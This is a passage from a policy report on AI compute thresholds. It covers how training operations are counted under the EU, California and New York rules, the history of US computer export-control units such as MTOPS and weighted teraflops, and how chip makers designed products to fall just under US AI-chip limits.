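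The treaty's third test, whether chips are "networked to perform workloads together", covers distributed training at any distance or speed, and the November rule's linked data centres probably cover much of it too. Both are hard to verify because inspectors, who can measure a cable directly, need access to the operator's software or records to see a shared workload. A drafter can use the physical tests as presumptions, counting chips in one building or on fast links together unless the owner shows that they do separate work. Chips that jointly train one model should count together wherever they are.

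Totals by owner or country are harder to evade with better networking because they don't depend on how the chips are connected. They also catch many harmless uses, as the semiconductor industry complained, so they suit a reporting requirement better than a ban. A regulator that knows who owns large numbers of chips can ask for records showing which sites are working together.

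## Counting the operations in a training run

Records of which chips worked together, and for how long, let a regulator estimate how many operations a training run took. The developer can make a second estimate from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on. If the two estimates differ widely, either someone used a wrong figure or the regulator and developer counted different things.

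### From the model and from the hardware

For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the usual approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The 6 stands for three multiply-accumulates per weight, at two operations each. The forward pass uses one, and the backward pass uses the other two to carry the error back to the previous layer and to work out how the weight should change. If a developer freezes some weights during fine-tuning, the chip skips that last calculation for them, so the 6 becomes a 4 for those weights.

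Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for the same model. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. At 40% utilisation they performed 4.4 × 10^25, or 16% more than the first estimate.

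Part of the gap arises because the first formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more operations as the text gets longer. For a model of this shape, it adds about 4% to the count when passages are 8,000 tokens long and 67% when they are 131,000. In a study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that only about 5% of the training used the longer passages, and that a detailed count comes to 4.06 × 10^25. The rest of the gap is probably idle time, since chip-hours include time lost to failures and restarts. Meta reported that over 90% of its time was productive. If the figure was 92%, the hardware estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10^25.

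Few models can be checked this closely. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models, and they recommend that developers report both.

"Utilisation" needs a definition, because monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is doing anything, which can be close to 100%. Using that figure would put Llama's total at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold. The *Issue Brief*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers), describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak speed, with no utilisation term, which gives the same inflated total.

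The first formula needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, because they use only some of their weights for each token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a tenth of its weights for each token, so its training took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Counting all the weights would wrongly give 6.6 × 10^25.

### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official counting rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of the most advanced models up to 3% of their global turnover.

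The Commission uses two counts. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, probably qualifies as "general-purpose" above 10^23 operations. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft figure was 10^22. For this test, a developer counts only the operations that directly contributed to changing the model's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with these exceptions:

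- testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- training a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers
- generating training data that is publicly accessible
- repeating calculations to save memory

The last exception, recalculation, affects the hardware estimate. A chip can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating everything adds about two operations per weight for each token, so the chip performs about eight instead of the six in the formula. A developer who measures utilisation from the chip's activity has to subtract the repeated work.

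Developers must count the operations used to generate synthetic training data, meaning data written by a model, unless the data is public. The count includes operations spent on text the developer discarded. Suppose a 405-billion-weight model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generating all the tokens takes 8.1 × 10^24 operations, while training a model of the same size on the trillion kept takes 2.4 × 10^24. If the developer publishes the data, the operations used to generate it are not counted.

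Erben and colleagues recommended excluding reusable synthetic data altogether, because it can be used to train many models and an auditor often can't tell which model generated it. They acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission's rule is closer to the Act, but a company that buys private data may be unable to find out how much computing was used to produce it.

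The Commission lets developers use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10^24 operations in good faith could therefore have used just over 10^25. Developers must also document their assumptions and make a first estimate before the main training run begins. If they expect to cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

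One of the Commission's examples seems to be off by far more than 30%. It estimates 6.5 × 10^23 operations for an unnamed model with 1 billion weights, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. Under the first formula, that many operations would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the examples. The description matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion weights and trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 6.6 × 10^22 operations. The two methods therefore put the model on opposite sides of the 10^23 line. Utilisation was probably well below 50%, and some of the chip-hours may have gone to running the larger models it learned from.

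The Commission's footnote on long texts also needs correcting. It allows the simple formula if a model has many more weights than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context, a test that practically any language model passes. The 2020 paper it cites, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, instead compares that twelfth with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and a twelfth of its 131,000-token context is about 10,900, close enough that attention adds the 67% mentioned above.

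The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. A new threshold would not change the counting rules unless the Commission also revised the guidelines.

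### Models that someone else modifies

When a developer keeps training its own model, the European Commission adds the new operations to the old total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission set the limit as a fraction because the same modification takes more operations on a larger model.

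The one-third limit on modifications leaves gaps. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training total is about 1.27 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify the model and stay under the limit. Training a new model with the same amount would put it above the EU's main threshold. If the company didn't know the original total and couldn't estimate it, its limit would be only 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

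Two companies can also produce a model above the threshold without either crossing a limit. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is over 10^25, but the second company has used less than a third of the original amount. If the first company had done all the training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

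Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They had found that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute improved general performance by about 2%. A simpler rule would add the modifier's operations to those of the original training run and apply the main threshold to the total, perhaps with an exemption for small modifications.

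### The wording in California and New York

President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 53 uses the same phrase and specifies that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the order had left unclear whether those later operations counted.

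The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. It also covered some models that learned from a larger model above the threshold, even if their own training was much smaller. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

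| Text | Which operations | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Generating training data | Answering users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Floating-point, equal at every precision | Counted | Counted unless public | Not counted |
| California's SB 53 | Integer or floating-point | Counted | Not specified | Not specified |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Any, including integer | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
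| Frontier Model Forum | Any, equal at every precision | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The word "integer" closes a possible loophole. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a company that trained a model partly in 8-bit integers could argue that those operations don't count. Heim and Koessler avoid the problem by counting "operations" of any type.

Even "operation" can be ambiguous when a new design changes the arithmetic. BitNet models restrict their weights to a few simple values, so a chip can replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would cut the total for a model like Llama 3.1 405B from 3.8 × 10^25 to 10^24. But they derived the 0.16 from energy use. The chip still does the additions, and if those are counted, the total would fall by half at most.

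A state law should also specify that a multiply-accumulate is two operations, as US export law does. Otherwise, a developer could count each one as a single operation and halve its total. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers ignore minor steps if doing so changes the total by less than 5%, which is sensible and much smaller than the twofold difference between these counting methods.

### The same count at 16 bits and 4 bits

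The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation the same, whatever its precision. A training run therefore has the same operation count at 16-bit or 4-bit precision, though its cost can differ severalfold. The table shows what 3.8 × 10^25 operations would require on Nvidia's B300 at 40% utilisation, with an illustrative price of $5 per chip-hour.

| Arithmetic | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 60 days | Cost |
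|---|---|---|---|
| All 16-bit | 10.6 million | 7,300 | $53 million |
| 85% 4-bit, 15% 16-bit | 3.1 million | 2,100 | $15 million |
| All 4-bit | 1.8 million | 1,200 | $9 million |

For a rule about models, counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, is more stable than using a chip score. A new chip can't change the total for a finished run, and a mostly 4-bit run needs only slightly more operations than a 16-bit one to produce an equally good model. But the count has become a worse guide to how much money and hardware a run takes. A threshold that once cost $50 million to reach would now cost $15 million.

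The number format also matters when someone outside the company checks the total. A cloud provider might know that a customer used 3.1 million B300-hours but not which formats it used. At 40% utilisation, that could mean 1.1 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits or 6.7 × 10^25 at 4 bits. The Commission's hardware formula uses the chip's peak speed but doesn't specify a format. When a chip's work in different formats can't be separated, Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed for the shortest format, which may overstate the total. It would be better to require developers to record the operations per second they achieved in each format.

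### Reinforcement learning

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as many operations as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, so including it would make little difference. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly says that pretraining made up 90–99% of the total when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, but that later stages can now take much more.

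Published figures for how much computing developers use after pretraining vary widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours to develop its reasoning model R1 from V3, adding about 5% to the 2.8 million that V3 had taken. In December 2025 it reported that the later training of V3.2 had used more than 10% as much computing as pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pretraining. The largest American developers rarely publish the split, so outsiders can't tell what is typical in 2026.

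Reinforcement learning's share of the operations matters near a threshold. If pretraining takes 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes half as many, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. The model is above California's threshold, but would be well below it if the state counted only pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem and then trains on them according to how well they scored. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight and training on it takes about six, for a total of eight. Suppose a model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt. That takes about 7 × 10^22 operations, 1% of the number used in its pretraining. The model would have to generate about 15 trillion tokens for reinforcement learning to use as many operations as pretraining.

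Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of chip-hours than of operations, because memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text. Applying the utilisation from pretraining to all the chip-hours would therefore overstate the total operation count. A developer should calculate the operations for each stage separately.

The total also depends on whether a rule counts the operations used to generate a model's attempts or only those used to train on them. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the operations. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the positions generated by self-play were useful mainly for training that particular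 model.

The European Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold also covers the operations used to write answers during training. The Commission excludes the operations used to train a model that scores those answers, but doesn't mention those used to run it. If a model with 405 billion weights reads every answer from one with 55 billion active weights, scoring takes nearly twice as many operations as writing the answers and training on them combined. The scoring operations contribute to the new model's capabilities, so a drafter should explicitly include them.

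### Computing spent on answers

A model can also improve its answers by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing per answer can make up for training with about 100 times fewer operations. On some tasks, a model trained with 10^24 operations might therefore match one trained with 10^26. They recommend that training thresholds account for this.

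Erben and colleagues would leave out the extra computing, because it usually happens after the developer has released the model. They would count it only when the developer uses the same techniques during training. The Commission's rules have much the same effect, and California's definition is also about training.

The number of operations used for a single answer is more relevant to what a model can do than the total for all its answers, which would mostly reflect how popular the model was. A model with 55 billion active weights that writes a trillion tokens a day uses about 1.1 × 10^23 operations daily. After two months, its answers would have taken as many operations as Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining. A regulator could instead require developers to report the most operations they allow per answer, and to test the model at that setting.

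Hardware limits, such as the US limit on data centres serving Chinese companies, already cover some of this computing because they apply no matter how customers use the chips.

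## Carrying a threshold over to new chips or a new unit

Hardware limits usually outlast the chips they were written for, so a regulator eventually has to restate a limit for new chips or in a new unit. The fullest precedent is the US control on computer exports, which until 2006 used MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the limit almost a thousandfold in eight years and then replaced the unit.

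### How officials calculated MTOPS

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) gives the calculation. (This agency later became the Bureau of Industry and Security.) It has three steps:

1. For each arithmetic unit, find how many millions of additions or multiplications it can do per second, whichever is higher. If the unit handles only integers, take a third of its additions.
2. Multiply by a length adjustment, 1/3 + bits/96, and keep the highest score across the number lengths the unit supports.
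3. Add up the scores, with a discount for every unit after the first.

In a large machine with fast enough links, the 2nd to 32nd units counted at 75%, the 33rd to 64th at 60%, the 65th to 256th at 45%, and the rest at 30%. A thousand processors of 100 MTOPS each therefore scored about 35,300 MTOPS instead of 100,000.

The length adjustment gave short operations more weight than TPP does. The next table shows how much one floating-point operation counts in each unit, relative to a 64-bit operation. It includes weighted teraflops, which replaced MTOPS.

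| Bits | MTOPS | Weighted teraflops | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

If a processor does twice as many operations per second each time the bit length halves, its MTOPS score is a third higher at 32 bits than at 64 and twice as high at 16, while its TPP stays the same.

### From 195 to 190,000

| Announced | Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (MTOPS) | What it governed |
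|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 195 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Most exports without a licence |
| August 2000 | 20,000 | 28,000 | Exports to "tier 3" countries, such as China, India and Russia |
| January 2001 | 28,000 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 85,000 | 190,000 | The same |

The early limits governed different things from the later ones, so the series is only a rough guide to how far the controls loosened.

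In 1999 the government promised to review the limits every six months. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) called 28,000 a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers up to that speed were widely available commercially. The law made the government wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before it could raise a related limit, the speed above which exporters had to give advance notice of a sale. That limit rose to 28,000 on 26 February 2001, after a six-month delay, and officials raised it again 22 days later, on 20 March.

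The government raised the threshold in 2002 in anticipation of new computers, telling Congress to expect a flood of machines with 32 Intel Itanium processors each, according to IT World Canada. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the justification focused on availability and did not fully address what the law required (GAO 2002). In December 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* had already called the whole system ineffective because a country could link many weaker computers together.

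### Weighted teraflops

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a new formula in export controls on computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, had agreed on the formula in December 2005.

The Bureau gave two main reasons for the change. Cheap microprocessors had gained fast short-word operations for multimedia, and MTOPS counted these operations, which overstated a machine's capability in scientific computing by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers at once. Officials considered vector machines much more important for national security.

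Since 1999, people had suggested alternatives ranging from counting processors to measuring memory and link bandwidth. The Bureau objected that these raised problems of definition or needed even more of the manufacturers' confidential data than MTOPS did.

The new unit was weighted teraflops (WT):

WT = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The 0.9 came from an analysis of important applications and Linpack results. The Bureau called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how other machines performed relative to vector ones. Under the new main limit of 0.75 WT, a country could buy a non-vector machine with up to 2.5 trillion operations per second, or a vector machine with up to 0.83 trillion.

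Ignoring short operations made sense for the scientific computers of 2006, but it would badly understate the performance of AI chips. An H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 20 WT at the lower weight. A B300 does a little over one trillion, or about 0.4 WT. In this unit the newer chip counts as about a fiftieth of the older one and falls below a limit that the United States once set for entire supercomputers.

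### Converting the old limits

For several minor limits, officials looked for a chip whose MTOPS score was close to the old limit, calculated its score in WT and rounded up. The lowest limit, 6 MTOPS, roughly matched the Intel 386, a PC processor from 1985, and became 0.00001 WT.

Rounding accounts for most of that number. At the 0.3 weight, 0.00001 WT is about 33 million 64-bit operations per second, while a 386 with a separate floating-point coprocessor performed roughly one million. Without the coprocessor, it would have scored zero, because the formula gives no credit to a processor that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

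The next table compares old and new limits from the 2006 rule. The last column would be the same in every row if a single conversion rate applied.

| Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (WT) | WT per million MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00001 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0.20 |
| 6,500 | 0.0015 | 0.23 |
| 12,000 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| 28,000 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 75,000 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 | 0.75 | 3.9 |

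A limit of 12,000 MTOPS was converted to a higher WT limit than one of 28,000 MTOPS. This could happen if officials matched the two limits to chips of very different designs, but it may just be a mistake.

The limit of 75,000, which covered software and technology for building computers, became 0.04 WT based on chip makers' projections of what they would be producing by the end of 2007. The Bureau's example was a dual-core Itanium running at 4 GHz, with a score of 0.0384 WT. Intel never sold an Itanium that fast. The score also looks four times too high, because each core did four operations per cycle, and at that rate the chip would score 0.0096 WT.

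The main limit changed the most. Converted at the same rates as the limits between 2,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS would have become about 0.04 or 0.05 WT. Officials chose 0.75 WT, 16 to 20 times as high. The old unit's discount for large machines, which the new unit lacks, could explain part of the difference, but less than a factor of three for a thousand processors. So most of the loosening was probably a policy decision introduced along with the new unit.

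### What the auditors found

GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached a similar conclusion from past export licences. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under a threshold of 0.75 WT, all but one of them could go to countries such as China and Russia without a licence or conditions. The President's report to Congress did not mention this, or that officials had identified 15 types of computer that would no longer need review.

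GAO also could not work out why officials had picked 0.75 over the other numbers they considered, because nobody had documented the steps. The agencies had relied partly on the TOP500 list to judge what other countries could already buy or build, and the list's entries come from the machines' owners and makers. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they had checked the list against test data on comparable American systems, but they did not show GAO how many systems they had checked.

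The Bureau said that every computer at or below 190,000 MTOPS was also below 0.75 WT, so the change could remove some computers from control but not add any. It expected licence applications to fall by about 90%, though that meant only six fewer in six months.

The change would have been easier to judge in two stages. The regulator first publishes the number in the new unit that changes the fewest existing decisions. It then argues separately for raising or lowering that number. This requires a test set like GAO's 29 computers, so that people can count how many change status at each stage.

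### Linking through an overlap

Statisticians call the first stage linking. They use something measured in both the old unit and the new one:

new limit = old limit × (overlap chip's score in the new unit ÷ its score in the old unit)

This works perfectly when every chip has the same ratio between the two scores, but the ratio varies among AI chips. If the United States restated its limit of 12,000,000 TPP for data centres serving Chinese companies as a limit on 16-bit speed, the new limit would depend on which overlap chip it used.

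| Overlap chip | New limit (16-bit operations per second) | H100s allowed | Rubins allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7.5 × 10^17 | 757 | 187 |
| B300 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 505 | 125 |
| Rubin | 3.4 × 10^17 | 346 | 85 |

The TPP limit allows 757 H100s or 85 Rubins, and no limit on 16-bit speed can reproduce both numbers. A 16-bit limit set to allow 757 H100s would allow more than twice as many Rubins as the TPP limit does, while one set to allow 85 Rubins would allow less than half as many H100s.

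A regulator has to decide whether it is worse to make a lawful data centre unlawful or to let a restricted one escape. Choosing the highest result rules out the first error, and is roughly what US officials did in 2006. Choosing the lowest rules out the second. If neither error is clearly worse, the best overlap chips are those that companies near the limit own, because the conversion is then wrong mainly for chips that hardly anyone has. The 2006 conversion of 6 MTOPS falls far short of this standard, because it relied on 386s, which almost nobody was still exporting.

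### Fixed weights, updated weights and drift

A unit that measures useful work has to specify which work. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they measure prices, because they have to pick the "basket" of goods whose cost they track. A Laspeyres index uses the basket people bought in the earlier period, and a Paasche index uses the basket from the later one. For chips, the basket is a list of jobs, and the time a chip takes for each job corresponds to the price of a good.

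Here is an example with two workloads and three invented chips. The figures are batches of work per hour.

| Chip | Training | Writing replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

When chip B replaces chip A, customers run three batches of training for every batch of replies. A takes four hours to run this basket of four batches and B takes 1.75, so B counts as 2.29 A's. By the time chip C replaces B, customers run one batch of training for every three of replies. B takes 3.25 hours to run the new basket and C takes two, so C counts as 1.63 B's. Multiplying the two ratios before rounding makes C count as 3.71 A's.

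But C is exactly twice as fast as A at both jobs, so it should count as 2 regardless of what customers do. Comparing A and C directly gives 2 with either basket, and comparing them through B also gives 2 as long as both links use the same basket.

| Route from A to C | B in A's | C in B's | C in A's | C's allowed under a limit of 1,000 A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old basket throughout | 2.29 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 500 |
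| New basket throughout | 1.23 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 500 |
| Basket updated at B | 2.29 | 1.63 | 3.71 | 269 |

The chained method counts B's training speed in full while training dominates, then counts B's slow replies against it once replies dominate. Both steps raise C's rating. If the baskets had come in the opposite order, C would have counted as only 1.08 A's, and an owner could have had 928 C's.

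This error, called chain drift, can build up. If every yearly link errs by 5% in the same direction, a limit is off by 63% after ten years. A regulator can test for drift by following the chain back to its starting point. In the example, going from chip A to chip B with the old basket and back with the new one gives chip A 1.86 times its original value.

Keeping the old basket avoids drift, but the unit then measures work that people have stopped doing. It also tends to understate the performance of new chips, because customers shift towards whatever a new chip does well. Statisticians often use the Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the old-basket and new-basket indexes. Here it makes B worth 1.68 A's. The Fisher index depends less on either basket, but a chain of Fisher links can still drift when the basket changes at every link.

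For a legal limit, keeping the unit stable seems more important than keeping its basket of jobs current. The regulator can use one published basket to compare each new chip directly with the original reference chip, rather than with the chip it replaces. When the basket becomes too old, the regulator can choose a new one and recalculate every registered chip's rating on the same day. This requires records of each chip's speed on each job, and perhaps a few working reference chips kept in a laboratory, since the makers will have stopped selling them.

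### Old numbers and existing licences

When US regulations measured computers in MTOPS, one section exempted certain computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a 30-day notice to Congress. Officials raised the main limit several times without noticing that section. By 2006 the exemption had no effect, because every computer that still needed a licence for national security reasons was far above 500 MTOPS. Writing a limit in one place and having other sections refer to it prevents this.

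An old unit can also remain in some rules after a new one replaces it in others. The 2006 rule removed MTOPS from the controls on computers but kept it in some controls on microprocessors, so exporters had to know both formulas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* gave them charts of the old and new levels and a guide to calculating WT.

A rule that changes a limit should also specify what happens to decisions made under the old one. The 1994 rule released exporters and their customers from most licence conditions once a computer no longer needed that kind of licence. It also let companies complete certain shipments already under way when it removed an exemption. An AI rule would need similar terms for clusters already running, because their owners can't easily shrink them.

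### Four ways to revise a limit

One option is to define the unit by a fixed reference chip, as the draft treaty does with its H100-equivalent. The limit stays the same until someone amends it, and owners can plan around it for years. But the reference has to be a written list of specifications, because if it is simply "an H100", better software for that chip could change the unit.

The limit could be **a rolling share of the frontier**, such as a tenth of the score of the fastest chip on sale. That limit would have been 1,583 TPP when the fastest chip was the H100, 6,000 with the B300 and 14,000 with Rubin. Nvidia's H20, at 2,368, would have gone from restricted to unrestricted with no change to the chip, and the H100 would become unrestricted once a new chip passed 158,320.

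A limit set at a fixed share of the frontier trails it by less time when the frontier grows faster. If the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, a limit at a share s of the frontier is ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g) years behind. A limit of one tenth is 3.3 years behind if the frontier doubles every year, but only 1.7 years behind if it quadruples. The regulator also has to know where the frontier is, which is hard when the largest clusters or newest chips are secret.

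The 2025 US rule for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, limits the number of transistors in a chip, and the limits rise on dates fixed in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) chose transistor count because both the foundry and the company packaging the chip can verify it. A foundry can't easily tell how fast a customer's chip will be, and some customers lie about it.

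Under the rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. One way is to have an approved designer vouch for the chip's performance. Another is for the foundry, or an approved packaging company, to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

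The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. If the process fits 140 million and the die measures 230 square millimetres, the estimate is 32.2 billion, which is over the limit. Real designs rarely pack transistors that tightly, so the foundry may instead estimate the count from the design file. If that gives 26 billion, the chip passes.

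An earlier guideline told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits. Even a threshold of 30 billion may be too high. The H200 has 80 billion transistors, according to TweakTown, and scores 15,832 TPP. A smaller chip with the same performance per transistor would reach the control threshold of 4,800 TPP with about 24 billion. It would need an export licence, but the foundry would have no reason to suspect this from its transistor count. As designers get more TPP from each transistor, raising the transistor threshold would widen the gap between it and the performance limit, which stays at 4,800 TPP.

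The schedule also gives one transistor limit for 2027 and another for "2029 or thereafter", but none for 2028. Under a literal reading, a chip with 33 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory passes in 2027, fails in 2028 and passes again in 2029. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended the same passage in April without filling the gap. It moved the deadline for chip designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December, partly to give the Bureau more time to process applications.

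A threshold that rises on a schedule works well only if the schedule predicts chip progress accurately. The transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises by a third between 2026 and 2029, or about 10% a year. If transistor counts in ordinary processors grew 20% a year, the successor to a 25-billion-transistor processor from 2026 would have 43 billion in 2029. That would exceed the limit, and the foundry would have to presume that the processor was a restricted AI chip.

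**Discretionary review** lets officials consider evidence that a formula does not cover, but it also lets them respond to pressure. Every change to the main MTOPS limits in the table was an increase. No measurement of computing would have led to the January 2026 rule on chips for China, which, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, helped implement President Trump's announcement that approved customers there could buy H200s in exchange for a share of the revenue.

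### Absolute capability and relative lead

The best method depends on whether the limit is meant to stop anyone reaching a given capability or to keep rivals a certain distance behind. The 2006 argument between GAO and the Defense Department was largely about this choice. The law required the President to assess every militarily significant use of the computers that a new limit would no longer cover. The President's report instead explained how the limit would preserve America's technological lead. Defense added that computers last only three to six years, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer the US government no longer finds useful may still have military uses for another country.

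GAO was right if the aim was to stop others from gaining a capability, because the amount of computing a weapons simulation needs doesn't rise when newer machines appear. The Defense Department had the better argument if the aim was to stay ahead of them.

In AI, better training methods widen the gap between a limit meant to preserve a relative lead and one meant to prevent a fixed capability. Suppose that over three years the largest clusters grow tenfold and better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a quarter. The first limit should then rise tenfold and the second should fall to a quarter of its original value, so if they started out equal, the first would end up forty times the second.

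| Method | To prevent a fixed capability | To preserve a relative lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference chip | Good, if the regulator lowers the limit as methods improve | Poor, because the limit becomes stricter as the frontier advances |
| Rolling share | Poor, because the limit loosens with every faster chip | Good, if the regulator can observe the frontier |
| Scheduled steps | Possible, with steps that go down | Possible, with steps that go up |
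| Discretionary review | Possible, if the law names this aim | Possible, if the law names this aim |

Wide availability is a third consideration, and it drove most of the increases in the MTOPS limit. Once computers are widely available, a control on them no longer works, which may be a good reason to drop it, but the computers aren't necessarily harmless. A regulator who raises a limit for this reason should say so and look for another way to prevent the uses the old limit was meant to stop.

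## How units have been gamed, and how rules responded

When a regulator revises a limit, chip makers can design products to fall just under the new one. The United States has set several limits on AI chips since October 2022, and Nvidia has released products a few per cent below most of them. These products were legal, and Nvidia announced several of them. "Gaming" here means meeting a limit while keeping most of the capability that officials wanted to withhold.

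### Cutting only what the rule measures

The October 2022 rule covered chips that met thresholds for both arithmetic performance and link speed. This excluded network switches, which have fast links but do almost no arithmetic. It also let a chip maker avoid the rule by keeping link speed below 600 gigabytes per second, without reducing arithmetic performance.

Within about a month Nvidia had announced the A800, an A100 with slower links, and in 2023 it slowed the H100's links too. Biren, a Shanghai company whose BR100 scored slightly higher than the H100 on paper, reportedly also slowed its chip's links. In November 2022 the Financial Times noticed that the link speed listed on Biren's website had dropped by a tenth.

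| Chip | TPP | Original links (GB/s) | Reduced links (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, sold as the A800 | 4,992 | 600 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100, sold as the H800 | 15,832 | 900 | 400 |
| Biren BR100 | 16,384 | 640 | 576 |

The slower links reduce performance less than the table suggests. In the example of Llama 3.1 405B split among eight chips, an H100 takes 0.81 microseconds per token and layer to do the arithmetic and 0.25 to exchange results. On an H800, the exchange takes 0.57 microseconds. Even if the H800 does nothing while it waits, it runs at 77% of the H100's speed. By the same calculation, the A800 runs at 94% of the A100's speed, because its arithmetic takes longer and the exchange is a smaller part of the total.

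Good engineers could recover some of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication, so the rest could keep calculating.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped its test of link speed. The A800 and H800 then came under control because Nvidia had never reduced their arithmetic speed. The Bureau also put Biren on a trade blacklist. By then, Nvidia had been able to sell the chips with slower links for about a year. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, equal to about 31,500 H100s by TPP.

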